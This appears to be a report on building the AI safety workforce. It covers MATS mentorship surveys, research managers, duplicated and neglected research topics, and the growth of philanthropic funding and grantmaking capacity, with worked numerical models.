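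Even with this modest amount of contact, 95% of the mentors surveyed said that an extra fellow would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said it would have taken time from their other fellows. Yet most received fewer fellows than they had asked for, because MATS could not afford to admit more. With more money, MATS would therefore have trained more people that winter, though senior researchers would have had less time for their own work. This fits poorly with the statement by Rocket and colleagues that mentors' time is the limiting constraint. In another cohort, of about 80 fellows, however, MATS found that some mentors accepted fewer fellows than it offered them.

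MATS had just over 20 mentors in its winter 2023–24 cohort. It now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, one of a set of unsigned MATS analyses from 2026 that seem to have been internal. If the new figure is right, willing mentors are not especially scarce at the largest fellowship. But many researchers who can spare two hours a week for twelve weeks could not supervise an employee for several years.

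MATS has raised its stipend to $6,400 a month for the cohort that starts in January 2027, from $5,000 in autumn 2026 and $4,800 in the winter of 2023–24. It also offers housing, meals and travel, and fellows on technical tracks can spend up to $16,000 a month on compute. Before the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS had cut its hourly rate from $40 to $30, which paid for about 18 more places. Former fellows had said that they would have come for $2,160 a month on average, and 35% would have come for nothing. But MATS could ask only people who had accepted the old rate, and it heard of one person who had not applied because of the new one.

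Security after the programme is a bigger worry. Rocket and colleagues asked fellows at the beginning and end of the programme about the obstacles to a successful career in AI safety. Most obstacles had shrunk by the end, but funding had become a bigger one, second only to a fellow's publication record, which more than 60% named. Poor application skills were probably not the main difficulty, because fellows had become much more confident about writing grant applications, and 30 of the 42 who applied to one fund for money to continue their work received it.

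Former fellows also lack contacts. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people replied, 46% of those eligible. MATS reported that more connections to possible collaborators would have helped 46% of respondents, and job recommendations would have helped 39%.

People outside the programmes may have to fund their own work. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, an essay by someone who spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, advises others with enough savings to start useful work unpaid. In the discussion below it, one person reported working full-time for five years without a salary, which had used up most of their savings. Another had seen people pressured to leave jobs or degrees when leaving would have put their families in financial trouble. The essayist had stayed at the EA Hotel, which gives people free or cheap food and lodging while they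 do such work, but which was running out of money.

Researchers from outside the United States and Britain face a further obstacle, because the main programmes and many employers are in those two countries. MATS helps fellows get an American J-1 visa, and the advertisement for *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* offers London as a fallback for people who can't get one. But a fellowship visa doesn't give them the right to work afterwards, and according to the essay on applying, employers rarely make clear whether they would consider a candidate without the required visa or residency.

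These surveys cover people who got into one unusually well-funded programme. An employee at a small nonprofit may earn more but have a worse supervisor, and a doctoral student in India may have no compute and nobody nearby who knows the subject. Surveys that reach researchers through employers and published papers would be more representative than surveys of alumni.

### Whether guidance improves research

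Selection may explain much of a fellowship's apparent success, as with the figures on how many alumni stay in the field. MATS staff acknowledged in 2024 that people usually need years to acquire the skills, while the program's research phase then lasted ten weeks. The program therefore depended heavily on selecting the right applicants, and staff found it more reliable to pick someone who was 90% of the way to having the skills than to teach even a very fast learner from scratch.

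Over the ten weeks of the winter programme, fellows' average rating of their own research taste, meaning their ability to choose and adjust a research direction, rose by 1.35 points out of 10, and their rating of their own technical skill rose by 1.53. But there was no comparison group, and ten weeks of full-time research would probably improve anyone. When Rocket and colleagues asked what fellows would otherwise have been doing, 24% said alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one.

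In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines people who were fairly sure with people who could not rule it out. Only 8% thought MATS had made the publication much better, and 24% thought it had sped it up by a month or more, according to MATS.

A later survey, which MATS ran in 2025, suggests that part of the benefit was help in getting noticed. Of the alumni surveyed, 32 credited increased skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Increased skill adds to what the field can do, while a reference may only help one good candidate get a job ahead of another, though it also helps if it stops an employer from hiring the wrong person.

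Evidence from other sciences has similar weaknesses. Tuma and Dolan's *What Makes a Good Match?* studied 565 science doctoral students at 70 American universities to find out what predicts good mentoring. Earlier research in workplaces and youth programmes had linked good mentoring relationships to better outcomes, but the paper describes research on academic mentoring as limited. Such links don't establish that mentoring caused the success, because promising students may attract attentive mentors, and students whose projects are going well may think better of their mentors. The National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019) recommends moving beyond one-off surveys, for example by having students record the mentoring they receive each day in a phone app.

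MATS could run a better test by offering a random half of its fellows an extra hour a week with a second mentor, then comparing the two halves' later work. If 60% of fellows normally publish and the extra hour raised that to 75%, MATS would need about 300 fellows, or two to three cohorts of the present size, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A smaller effect would take much longer to detect. It is reasonable to believe that guidance helps, since juniors and mentors both say so, but there is no sound estimate of how much it helps, and there won't be until someone runs such an experiment.

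### Research managers

A research manager meets each fellow weekly to discuss progress and obstacles, helps with planning, and warns the mentor of problems. MATS first tried this in autumn 2023 with one mentor, Ethan Perez, who said the manager's notes provided almost all the value of his individual check-ins with fellows. The arrangement is meant to let someone who doesn't set research directions take over part of a supervisor's job.

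At the end of the winter programme, the median fellow and the median mentor both thought research management had helped them accomplish 10% more. The median mentor valued it as much as a $3,000 grant, and the median fellow as much as a $1,000 grant. In a recruitment post by MATS, the senior research manager Daniel Filan cites a higher average for fellows, 18%. He reasons that a manager who looks after six fellows therefore adds about as much as one extra fellow, though he thinks it is not obvious that the estimates are accurate. At the winter median of 10%, the manager would add as much as 0.6 of a fellow.

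Research managers seem to help fellows more than they save mentors time. Fellows together reported about 1,200 additional productive hours, and mentors reported 130. The median mentor gained four hours over ten weeks. Most mentors who answered said they would probably not have given fellows this help themselves, which means that much of the managers' work added to mentors' support rather than replacing it.

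A mentor who spends two hours a week on each of three fellows spends 60 hours on them over ten weeks. If she used the four hours she saved to supervise more juniors, she could take on about 7% more. In the growth model, that raises the growth in seniors from 10% a year to about 11%. The gain would be larger if managers could take over more of the supervision, and 40% of mentors who had a manager suggested that the manager would do the job better with more research experience.

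Efforts to hire managers with more experience could draw on the same small pool of people as the research teams. But some current managers, including Filan, who has a doctorate in AI, did not want research careers. Another manager came from plasma physics. Such people can strengthen supervision without reducing the number of senior researchers.

### Longer placements and standard assessments

Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Some wanted longer trials for that reason. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many candidates.

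Longer placements are already common. MATS says that over 80% of its fellows get a further 6 to 12 months. In the publication records in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which cover four earlier cohorts, 75% of the fellows who apparently stayed for an extension have published since, compared with 59% of the others. This difference could have arisen even if the extra supervision had no effect, because MATS chose whom to keep partly on their mentors' endorsements and the extension gave them more time to finish a paper.

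Longer training also means that each junior takes up a place with a supervisor for longer. If training in the growth model took five years instead of four and each senior could still supervise only three juniors at a time, the share of juniors who become seniors would have to rise from 40% to 55% to keep growth at 10%. An extension is more likely to be worthwhile for someone close to working independently, who needs little of a mentor's time.

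Employers also asked for each fellow's mentor to complete a standard assessment of qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. They learn little from ordinary academic references because, as one employer put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. They would learn more from a rating by a safety researcher whose standards they know.

Mentors at MATS already rate fellows on four qualities: technical skill in their subject, how well they carry out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to its aims. In MATS's analysis of four cohorts, a single overall impression accounted for 60–69% of the variation in these ratings, so a mentor who thought highly of a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. An employer choosing between an Iterator and a future Connector would therefore learn less from these scores than from four independent ratings.

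Other measures do not clearly fill the gap. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found almost no relationship between reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans and later publication. The grades' correlation with mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 to 0.06 over three cohorts, although the grading criteria also changed. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information in fellows' applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. A programming test strongly influenced who was admitted but did not predict those ratings, according to MATS (2026).

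A standard assessment would be easy to try. Two mentors could independently rate the same fellow, and the programme could check after two years whose ratings had predicted independent work. Mentors might rate less honestly once the ratings affected hiring, because they want their fellows to find jobs. A better assessment could prevent some bad hires, but it would not give senior researchers more time to supervise.

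### Seniors from industry and universities

An organisation can avoid the four-year wait by hiring people who have already led research or engineering teams elsewhere. In the growth model, if five such people join each year for every 100 seniors in the field, growth rises from 10% to 13%. Ten would raise it to 16%, nearly as much as doubling the number of juniors each senior takes on would. If the newcomers need no training, hiring them adds no work for existing supervisors.

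How much training outside recruits need depends on the job. Interviewees in 2024 said that organisations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers with little exposure to AI safety. They said Iterators from other fields could need six months or more to learn the subject, and Connectors were nearly impossible to hire from outside because reasoning well about AI safety took long practice. Outside recruitment is therefore most promising for Amplifiers such as the managers that growing organisations lack. An experienced engineering manager could run a team's projects and look after its junior staff while a safety researcher chooses the questions.

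Supervision also depends on whether experienced researchers will move into the field. Some would have to accept lower pay, judging by METR's vacancies, and a professor may not want to leave a permanent post. Paying a professor to supervise two safety students at their own university might cost less than persuading the professor to move. The students would have an experienced researcher to guide them, but perhaps nobody who could tell them whether their project matters for safety.

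### Researchers who start without a mentor

In the growth model, every senior was once somebody's junior or came from another field. Some people in the field think newcomers should stop waiting for a supervisor. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* advises them to choose a risk, find out who is already working on it, and offer those people specific help. One person behind the essay had put a competent volunteer in charge of an organisation that runs a website of resources for newcomers, and thought it had improved a great deal under him.

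Stories like this show that the route exists, but people who tried it and gave up are less likely to write about it. Running a website is also different from learning to lead research. The Apollo researcher advises people to start projects without asking anyone's permission, but thinks working alone is much harder than working with a mentor or collaborators. Several 2024 interviewees thought that Connectors, the most independent of the three types, needed to argue regularly with experienced people to turn their first ideas into workable plans. One of the essay's readers warned that a newcomer to policy without contacts or knowledge can do real damage.

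The essay's readers also disagreed about why newcomers can't find places. One thought there wasn't enough money to create the jobs. Another thought donors had provided plenty, and that vetting and mentoring were scarcer. Neither offered data. The winter cohort at MATS partly supports both views, since its mentors would have accepted more fellows if there had been money for them, but mostly by giving up some of their own research.

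The size of the shortage depends heavily on how many capable researchers teach themselves. If one in three new senior researchers had learned without a supervisor, and the model's other numbers stayed the same, the number of senior researchers would grow by 15% a year instead of 10%. Today's senior researchers could easily say how they learned and who, if anyone, supervised them.

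## Finding out whether poor coordination wastes effort

If senior researchers are scarce, the field loses a lot when two of them unknowingly lead the same project. People who complain about poor coordination usually mean this kind of duplication, but poor coordination can waste effort in other ways. An important topic may attract nobody, a good applicant may never hear of the programme that would have accepted her, and a useful result may never reach the people who could apply it.

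| Failure | Evidence for it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended duplication | Near-identical papers by teams that learned of each other late | Deliberate replication, or one team submitting the same paper twice |
| Neglected topics | Little work in areas where experts think more would help most | Work that nobody publishes |
| Lost candidates | Rejected applicants who would have suited another programme but never reached it | Applicants who knew of the other programme and chose something else |
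| Unused results | People who needed a finding and did not know of it | People who knew of it and thought it too costly to apply |

### Duplicated research

An investigator could begin by searching for papers with very similar abstracts. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of about 800 links, contains one obvious pair. Daniel Tan's team and Nevan Wichers's team both published papers on "inoculation prompting", which means telling a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn misbehaviour as a general habit.

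The shared name suggests that the teams were in touch before they published. To find out whether either wasted effort, someone would have to ask them when they learned of each other and what they would have done had they known sooner. They lost nothing if they made contact in the first week and tested the method on different models, but if they found out after eight months, one team might have preferred to spend that time on something else.

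Some near-identical papers don't result from poor coordination. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing problem at AAAI, a large AI conference, where people submit substantially the same paper to several venues without disclosing it. An investigator would need to compare author lists to exclude these papers. A search of published papers also misses every project that a team abandoned because a rival finished first, and those projects may have wasted the most effort.

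Researchers could prevent some duplication by announcing their plans, but AI tools may be making such announcements riskier. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. He thinks mathematicians may respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. Safety researchers could also worry about being beaten to a result, though there seems to be no data on how many do.

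### Neglected topics

The BlueDot-funded team that counted conference papers also sorted its 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics. Interpretability had 657 papers, alignment training 457, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) 286. These four topics make up 73% of the total. The team found only five papers on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it, and two on AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests of their own. Silva also found that interpretability was the largest topic, with about 35% of safety papers.

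The topics with the fewest papers are probably less neglected than they look. Each paper counts under only one topic, so a paper that uses a model organism to study deception may be counted under deception rather than model organisms. AI welfare arguably isn't part of AI safety if safety means preventing large-scale harm to people. Much safety work also never goes to a conference. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time writing papers. The conferences had only nine papers on control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its overseers. But Arb Research names Redwood Research, Britain's AI Security Institute and three frontier labs among those working on it.

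To call a topic neglected, we also need some idea of how much work it deserves. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), produced for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, divides technical research into 105 areas and ranks them. The survey team invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written relevant papers, to rate the areas they knew. Only 53 did so, between December 2024 and March 2025.

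Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. One was that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to measure how promising each area was, and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings. The table matches conference topics with the most similar survey areas, though the matches are approximate.

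| Conference topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Similar survey areas, with rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Validating and applying methods, 13th; foundations, 55th; feature and circuit analysis, 60th |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Robustness to perturbations, 65th |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, 2nd; cyber evaluations, 5th |
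| Monitoring | 53 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, 4th |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Metrics and evaluations, 7th; security, 8th |
| Control | 9 | Control of untrusted models, 15th |

On this evidence, researchers write many papers on areas that experts rate poorly and few on areas they rate highly. Some of the papers were written too early to follow the 2025 ranking, but this explains little of the mismatch because three-quarters date from 2025 or 2026. Unpublished work probably explains more, since company staff, government institutes and nonprofits such as METR do much of the testing for dangerous capabilities.

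The ranking is also fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, forecasting new capabilities as models grow, and all three gave it the maximum score. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have dropped to third. Respondents disagreed about feature and circuit analysis more than about almost any other area, so its low rank does not mean experts agree it is unpromising. Because people rated areas they knew, some were presumably rating their own work.

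Even a reliable ranking wouldn't show how many papers each topic should have. A valuable topic may need only two teams, and the statement about importance was about solving a whole problem, not adding one more team. The statement about an extra $10 million is a better guide to where the next team should go. On that statement, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations score 4.33 out of 5, against 3 for robustness to perturbations and 3.17 for feature and circuit analysis.

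Other efforts to set research priorities involved more people but didn't produce a ranking that anyone could compare with actual effort. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Its writers combined existing agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, then revised the text through several rounds of feedback. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which was produced in a similar way after a May 2026 meeting with participants from 13 countries. It gives special weight to misuse, to models that anyone can download, and to models that can tell when they are being tested.

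*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranked areas within the narrower field of AI security. Its organisers interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people scored areas for importance and cost-effectiveness, counting effort as part of the cost. Seven other experts judged how difficult each area would be in practice.

Some of these lists draw on the same sources, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. For example, the IAPS survey took its first list of areas largely from an overview of open problems by Usman Anwar and colleagues, which the 2025 consensus also used.

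Which work looks neglected also depends on which experts are asked. Silva reports that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Only 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Someone who shares her concerns would say that studies of people and of systems in use are neglected. The IAPS survey can't settle this because none of its areas on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy got enough ratings to be ranked.

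A count of full-time staff by topic would be better evidence than a count of papers. Arb Research estimates staff for some topics, but only roughly. For example, its estimate for unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) is 10 to 50 full-time equivalents.

### Rejected applicants

SPAR, a programme that pairs applicants with research mentors, tells them it can't take everyone who would be an excellent fit. Its mentors choose by different criteria, so an applicant one mentor rejects may suit another mentor or another programme. Some programmes already recommend such applicants elsewhere, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, but nobody seems to have published how often they do this or what happens to those applicants.

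People have proposed several ways for programmes to coordinate how they handle applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that rejection emails list similar programmes, that applicants who narrowly miss one programme go straight to the second round at another, and that organisations share a database of strong rejected candidates who have agreed to be included. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, written by someone who has been rejected many times, asks fellowships to write references for promising people they turn down. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* includes a proposal for common recruitment and shared rosters from which several organisations could hire. In an online discussion, one person suggested a common pre-application to quickly screen out people with no realistic chance.

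These proposals could have quite different effects. Take the earlier screening example, with a correlation of 0.5 between scores and true quality, and suppose two programmes with 30 places each consider the same 1,000 applicants.

| How the two programmes choose | How many of the best 30 get in |
|---|---|
| One set of scores fills all 60 places | 9 |
| Each programme scores everyone and decides alone | 11 |
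| Each programme scores everyone, and they combine the scores | 13 |

A common screening stage would save reviewers a great deal of work, but a good applicant whom it misjudged would lose every chance at once. Sharing independent assessments does better than either alternative, though both programmes still have to read all the applications. (The programmes could also combine the methods and use a common stage only to reject obviously unsuitable people.)

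Referrals would probably help most where a programme has empty places, as many fellowships do, because a referred applicant then displaces nobody.

No one appears to have reported a trial of any of these ideas, although a trial would be cheap. A programme could take 200 applicants who narrowly missed a place, choose 100 at random, and send them straight to interviews at other programmes. A year later, it could compare how many in each group were working on AI safety. The other programmes would also need to record whether each referred applicant they accepted filled an empty place or displaced another applicant.

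### Results that do not reach users

One way to look for isolated groups is to see who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that most chains of collaborators linking the two fields ran through a handful of people. If researchers who wrote only about safety or only about ethics had chosen partners at random, about half the pairs would have been within one field. But co-authors probably get the same field label from their shared paper, which makes the fields look more separate than they are.

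Much of the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research may be harmless, because the two fields often study different things. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports that most work on models' internal mechanisms appears only in the safety literature, while effects on labour and the environment feature much more in the ethics literature. A researcher who studies working conditions loses little by missing a paper on those mechanisms. Because people can use a finding without meeting the people who produced it, citations would be a better test than co-authorship, especially in areas both fields study, such as human oversight.

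The most important users are the companies that build and deploy AI. The 2026 consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It describes the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse imagery as comparatively mature, with standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can't remove as the remaining difficulties. It attributes the failures to weak incentives and accountability, and does not suggest that developers lacked information. If this is right, better communication among researchers would prevent few of these incidents.

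To learn whether companies don't know about safety methods or choose not to use them, an investigator could pick twenty methods that independent teams have replicated and ask the relevant engineers at each company whether they know of each one, whether they use it, and if not, why. Better coordination might help if the engineers had never heard of a method, but it would not help if they had tested it and found it made their product slower.

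### What the coordinating bodies change

Funders have the most direct influence on which projects go ahead. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, invited proposals in 21 research areas in early 2025 and wanted to spend $40 million on them. With such a call, a funder tells researchers what it considers neglected and pays them to work on it. But some applicants would have done the same research without the grant. The funder could estimate how many by checking how many of the teams it narrowly rejected went ahead with other money.

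Other efforts try to reduce waste by sharing information. Arb Research publishes its review every year so that newcomers can see what others are doing, learn which ideas have failed and find people to ask. To prepare the 2025 edition, its staff and their software went through every alignment paper on a large preprint server, all posts on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. They spent about two hours on each entry and say they lack specialist knowledge of almost all the topics. A newcomer who learns from the review that someone is already working on her idea could save months, but there is no published count of how often that happens. People in shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley get similar information through conversation, and there is a similar lack of data on how often it saves them work.

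Governments and companies also work together. Staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and of the European AI Office contributed to the 2026 consensus. So did Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several labs founded in 2023. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and each published its findings, which shows that direct competitors can share some safety work. They called the exercise a pilot. It would be more useful to know whether either company changed a model or a test as a result.

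So far, the visible output of these bodies is mostly meetings and documents. The conference data would offer a simple way to check whether the Singapore documents influenced research. If the number of papers on topics new to the 2026 list grows faster over the next two years than the number on similar topics it left out, the list may have influenced researchers. The list could also have recorded a trend that had already begun, so the check would need to compare growth before and after the list was published.

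### The case for leaving teams alone

A good reason to want less coordination is that duplicated work can serve as a check. If two teams independently find that a method works, their result is much more believable than one team's, and telling the second team to stop would remove that check. This matters particularly in AI safety, because small differences in how researchers set up a test can change what a model does.

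Nobody knows which approach will work. In a report on Arb Research's list for 2025, a Google DeepMind team describes poor results from sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and gives them a lower priority. In the same year, Anthropic published tools for tracing the circuits inside models. A committee assigning research topics would have had to choose between two expert teams and might have stopped the wrong one.

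Mistakes in a central agenda also spread to everyone who follows it. About 15 experts helped draw up the IAPS survey's list of 105 research directions, but respondents still suggested 16 that were missing. If all funders had kept to that list, none of the 16 would have received money. The danger is greater in a field where one foundation supplies most of the philanthropic funding.

Coordination also takes time, much of it from senior people. One AI governance researcher, replying to someone who felt another team had beaten them to a project, thought the field already coordinates more across organisations than most academic fields do, and was hesitant about adding more.

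A small example shows how much is at stake. Suppose five teams can work on approach A, which has a 60% chance of being sound, or on approach B, which has a 30% chance. No team can succeed with an unsound approach. If an approach is sound, each team working on it has a chance *q* of making it work, independently of the others. With *n* teams on A and the rest on B, the chance that at least one team succeeds is:

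1 − [1 − 0.6 × (1 − (1 − q)^n)] × [1 − 0.3 × (1 − (1 − q)^(5−n))]

The first two columns of results use this formula. The last column assumes instead that a sound approach works if at least four teams pool their efforts and fails otherwise.

| Teams on A and B | Each team has a 50% chance | Each team has a 5% chance | Four teams must work together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 58% | 14% | 60% |
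| 4 and 1 | 63% | 12% | 60% |
| 3 and 2 | 63% | 11% | 0% |
| 2 and 3 | 59% | 10% | 0% |

If each team is likely to succeed with a sound approach, the five teams should split between A and B. Four teams on A will almost certainly make it work if it can work, so adding the fifth to A would raise the overall chance of success by only 2 percentage points, while adding it to B would raise it by 7. If each team is unlikely to succeed, a success by the fifth team on A would probably be the only one, so all five should choose the more promising approach. They should also work on the same approach when it needs a large joint effort.

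Now suppose each team has a 50% chance and decides without knowing what the others are doing. If all five judge A more promising, they all choose it and have a 58% chance, 5 points below the best arrangement. If the teams disagree, with each having a 60% chance of preferring A, they spread out by accident and have a 60% chance on average. A planner who knew the true odds would add only 3 points to that, while one who wrongly put all five teams on B would lower the chance to 29%.

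In this example, bad central direction loses far more than good central direction gains. Sharing information is safer than assigning topics. A team that learns four others have chosen A can decide whether to try B, and a team with good reason to replicate someone's work can still do so.

### Measuring the waste

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much effort the field wastes through poor coordination. To produce one, investigators would need a list of projects recorded as each began, including those never finished, and the staff time spent on each. They would have to ask teams when the teams learned of overlapping work and what they would otherwise have done, then subtract the value of any useful replication. They would also have to compare how the field divided its work with a division that someone could reasonably have chosen at the time, since failed approaches look wasteful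 in hindsight.

The share of effort wasted could be smaller than the anecdotes suggest. Suppose a field has 100 projects of 20 person-months each, each run by a different team. Eight teams discover a rival project only after each has spent five person-months on work it would otherwise have dropped, and half of that work is useful as replication. The field has then wasted 20 of its 2,000 person-months, or 1%, although 8% of its teams could report duplication.

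Neglecting some topics could waste much more effort than duplicating work. If a fifth of the field's effort would achieve twice as much on other topics, moving it there would raise the field's total output by 20%. But duplication is easier to study because the 2,328 classified papers are public. Within a few weeks, someone could find the 100 most similar pairs of papers by different teams and write to those teams.

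## Comparing people with money, compute, access and time

A funder convinced that AI safety lacks people might still do more good by paying for something else. Others in the field say it mainly lacks money, grantmakers, computing power, access to models, time, good ideas, or labs and governments willing to act on the ideas it already has. Several of these shortages could limit progress at once, and some, such as a lack of grantmakers, are themselves shortages of people.

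### Money and where it comes from

The field has far more money than it did in 2015, when Todd first wrote about talent gaps. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the small funding platform Manifund, lists 13 philanthropic funders and estimates how much each gives to AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
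| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026. Its share is falling only because other funders' contributions are growing even faster than its own.

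The 2026 column is partly guesswork. By November the OpenAI Foundation still had not published a list of its AI safety grants, and Longview had taken down the page that gave its target of $200 million. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The table also omits government funding and labs' spending on their own safety teams. Coefficient Giving's growth is better documented. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building. Coefficient committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone.

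Organisations other than the labs had about 1,000 FTEs at the start of 2026, on the middle estimate given earlier, so $1.85 billion comes to nearly $1.9 million per FTE. Even METR, which pays unusually well, probably spends a third of that per employee. The figure is high partly because large grants cover several years. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three. McAleese also probably missed many people, but even with twice as many staff, the figure would be over $900,000 each. Funding is clearly growing faster than the workforce.

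Even so, not every good project gets funded. In 2026 a new initiative called grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 small projects out of 581 that applied. According to Manifund, reviewers had endorsed 91. If all 33 winners were among those, 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8 million, about a thousandth of what the 13 funders expect to give this year. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS's mentors likewise wanted more fellows than the programme could pay for.

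Coefficient, the largest funder, also doesn't support some kinds of work. It gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. As a private foundation, Good Ventures cannot pay for election campaigns and can support very little lobbying. Todd wrote in January 2025 that it had also stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds could suffer, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as the forum LessWrong. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a discussion page, argued that such an important funder should say openly what it won't support, though they did not object to donors declining work that conflicts with their values. Someone who cares about an area Coefficient won't fund might decide to earn money and donate to it instead of working in it.

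Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Coefficient wants to advise those donors, so it has an interest in saying this. Still, few funders would volunteer that their own last dollar is worth so much less, and Coefficient's explanation, that other donors can fund things Good Ventures can't, is plausible. If the estimate is right, money still limits work such as lobbying even though it is plentiful for technical research, so no single answer fits the whole field.

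Independent donors are about to become much richer. When Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026, the market valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. TechCrunch estimates other Anthropic money at about $80 billion in a company fund, $23 billion in employees' pledges and $53 billion in company matching, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

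Only part of this money will go to AI safety, and nobody knows how much. The company fund exists to increase AI's benefits to humanity, and its first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. If the founders gave away their $112 billion over 20 years and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, a little over half of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring, the share price may fall, and some donations will go into accounts that let donors take years to distribute the money. As of July 2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* had found few large donors new to the field, apart from the OpenAI Foundation.

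An organisation that hires in anticipation of this money takes a risk. In 2022 the cryptocurrency company FTX funded AI safety generously and then collapsed. One participant in a recent online discussion recalled that many people had left well-paid jobs to start safety projects, and within months were competing with more applicants for about as much money as before. Some people also worry that donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic will favour technical research over campaigns to restrain AI companies.

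### The people who give money away

Foundations need people to decide where their money goes. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker now at Astralis, estimated in 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. The number depends on who counts as a grantmaker. Manifund lists 43 people on the AI-focused grantmaking teams at Coefficient and ten in Longview's AI programme, so these two funders alone account for 53 people, near the top of Hazell's range. Manifund also mentions about 40 part-time "speculators" at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), each of whom can give away $400,000 to $500,000, and 15 part-time evaluators at a new fund, Lightcone Commons.

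Luke Muehlhauser made the strongest claim about this shortage while recruiting for Coefficient. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), he said that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he said, the money would usually stay in an account for another year.

His figure of $30 million for a newcomer is higher than the average. Coefficient expects to give about $1 billion in 2026 with 43 people on its AI grantmaking teams, or about $23 million each, though some of the 43 joined during the year or may do other work. If the money would otherwise be spent a year later, the grantmaker adds only the benefit of spending it sooner and perhaps more wisely, which is much smaller than the benefit of the grants themselves.

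There is some evidence that more staff lead to more good grants. Coefficient's technical safety team roughly tripled, and its annual grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Hazell said the quality of the grants per dollar had stayed about the same. If the new staff had only been finding worse projects, it should have fallen. However, the grantmakers were judging their own grants, most of which were too recent to have produced much.

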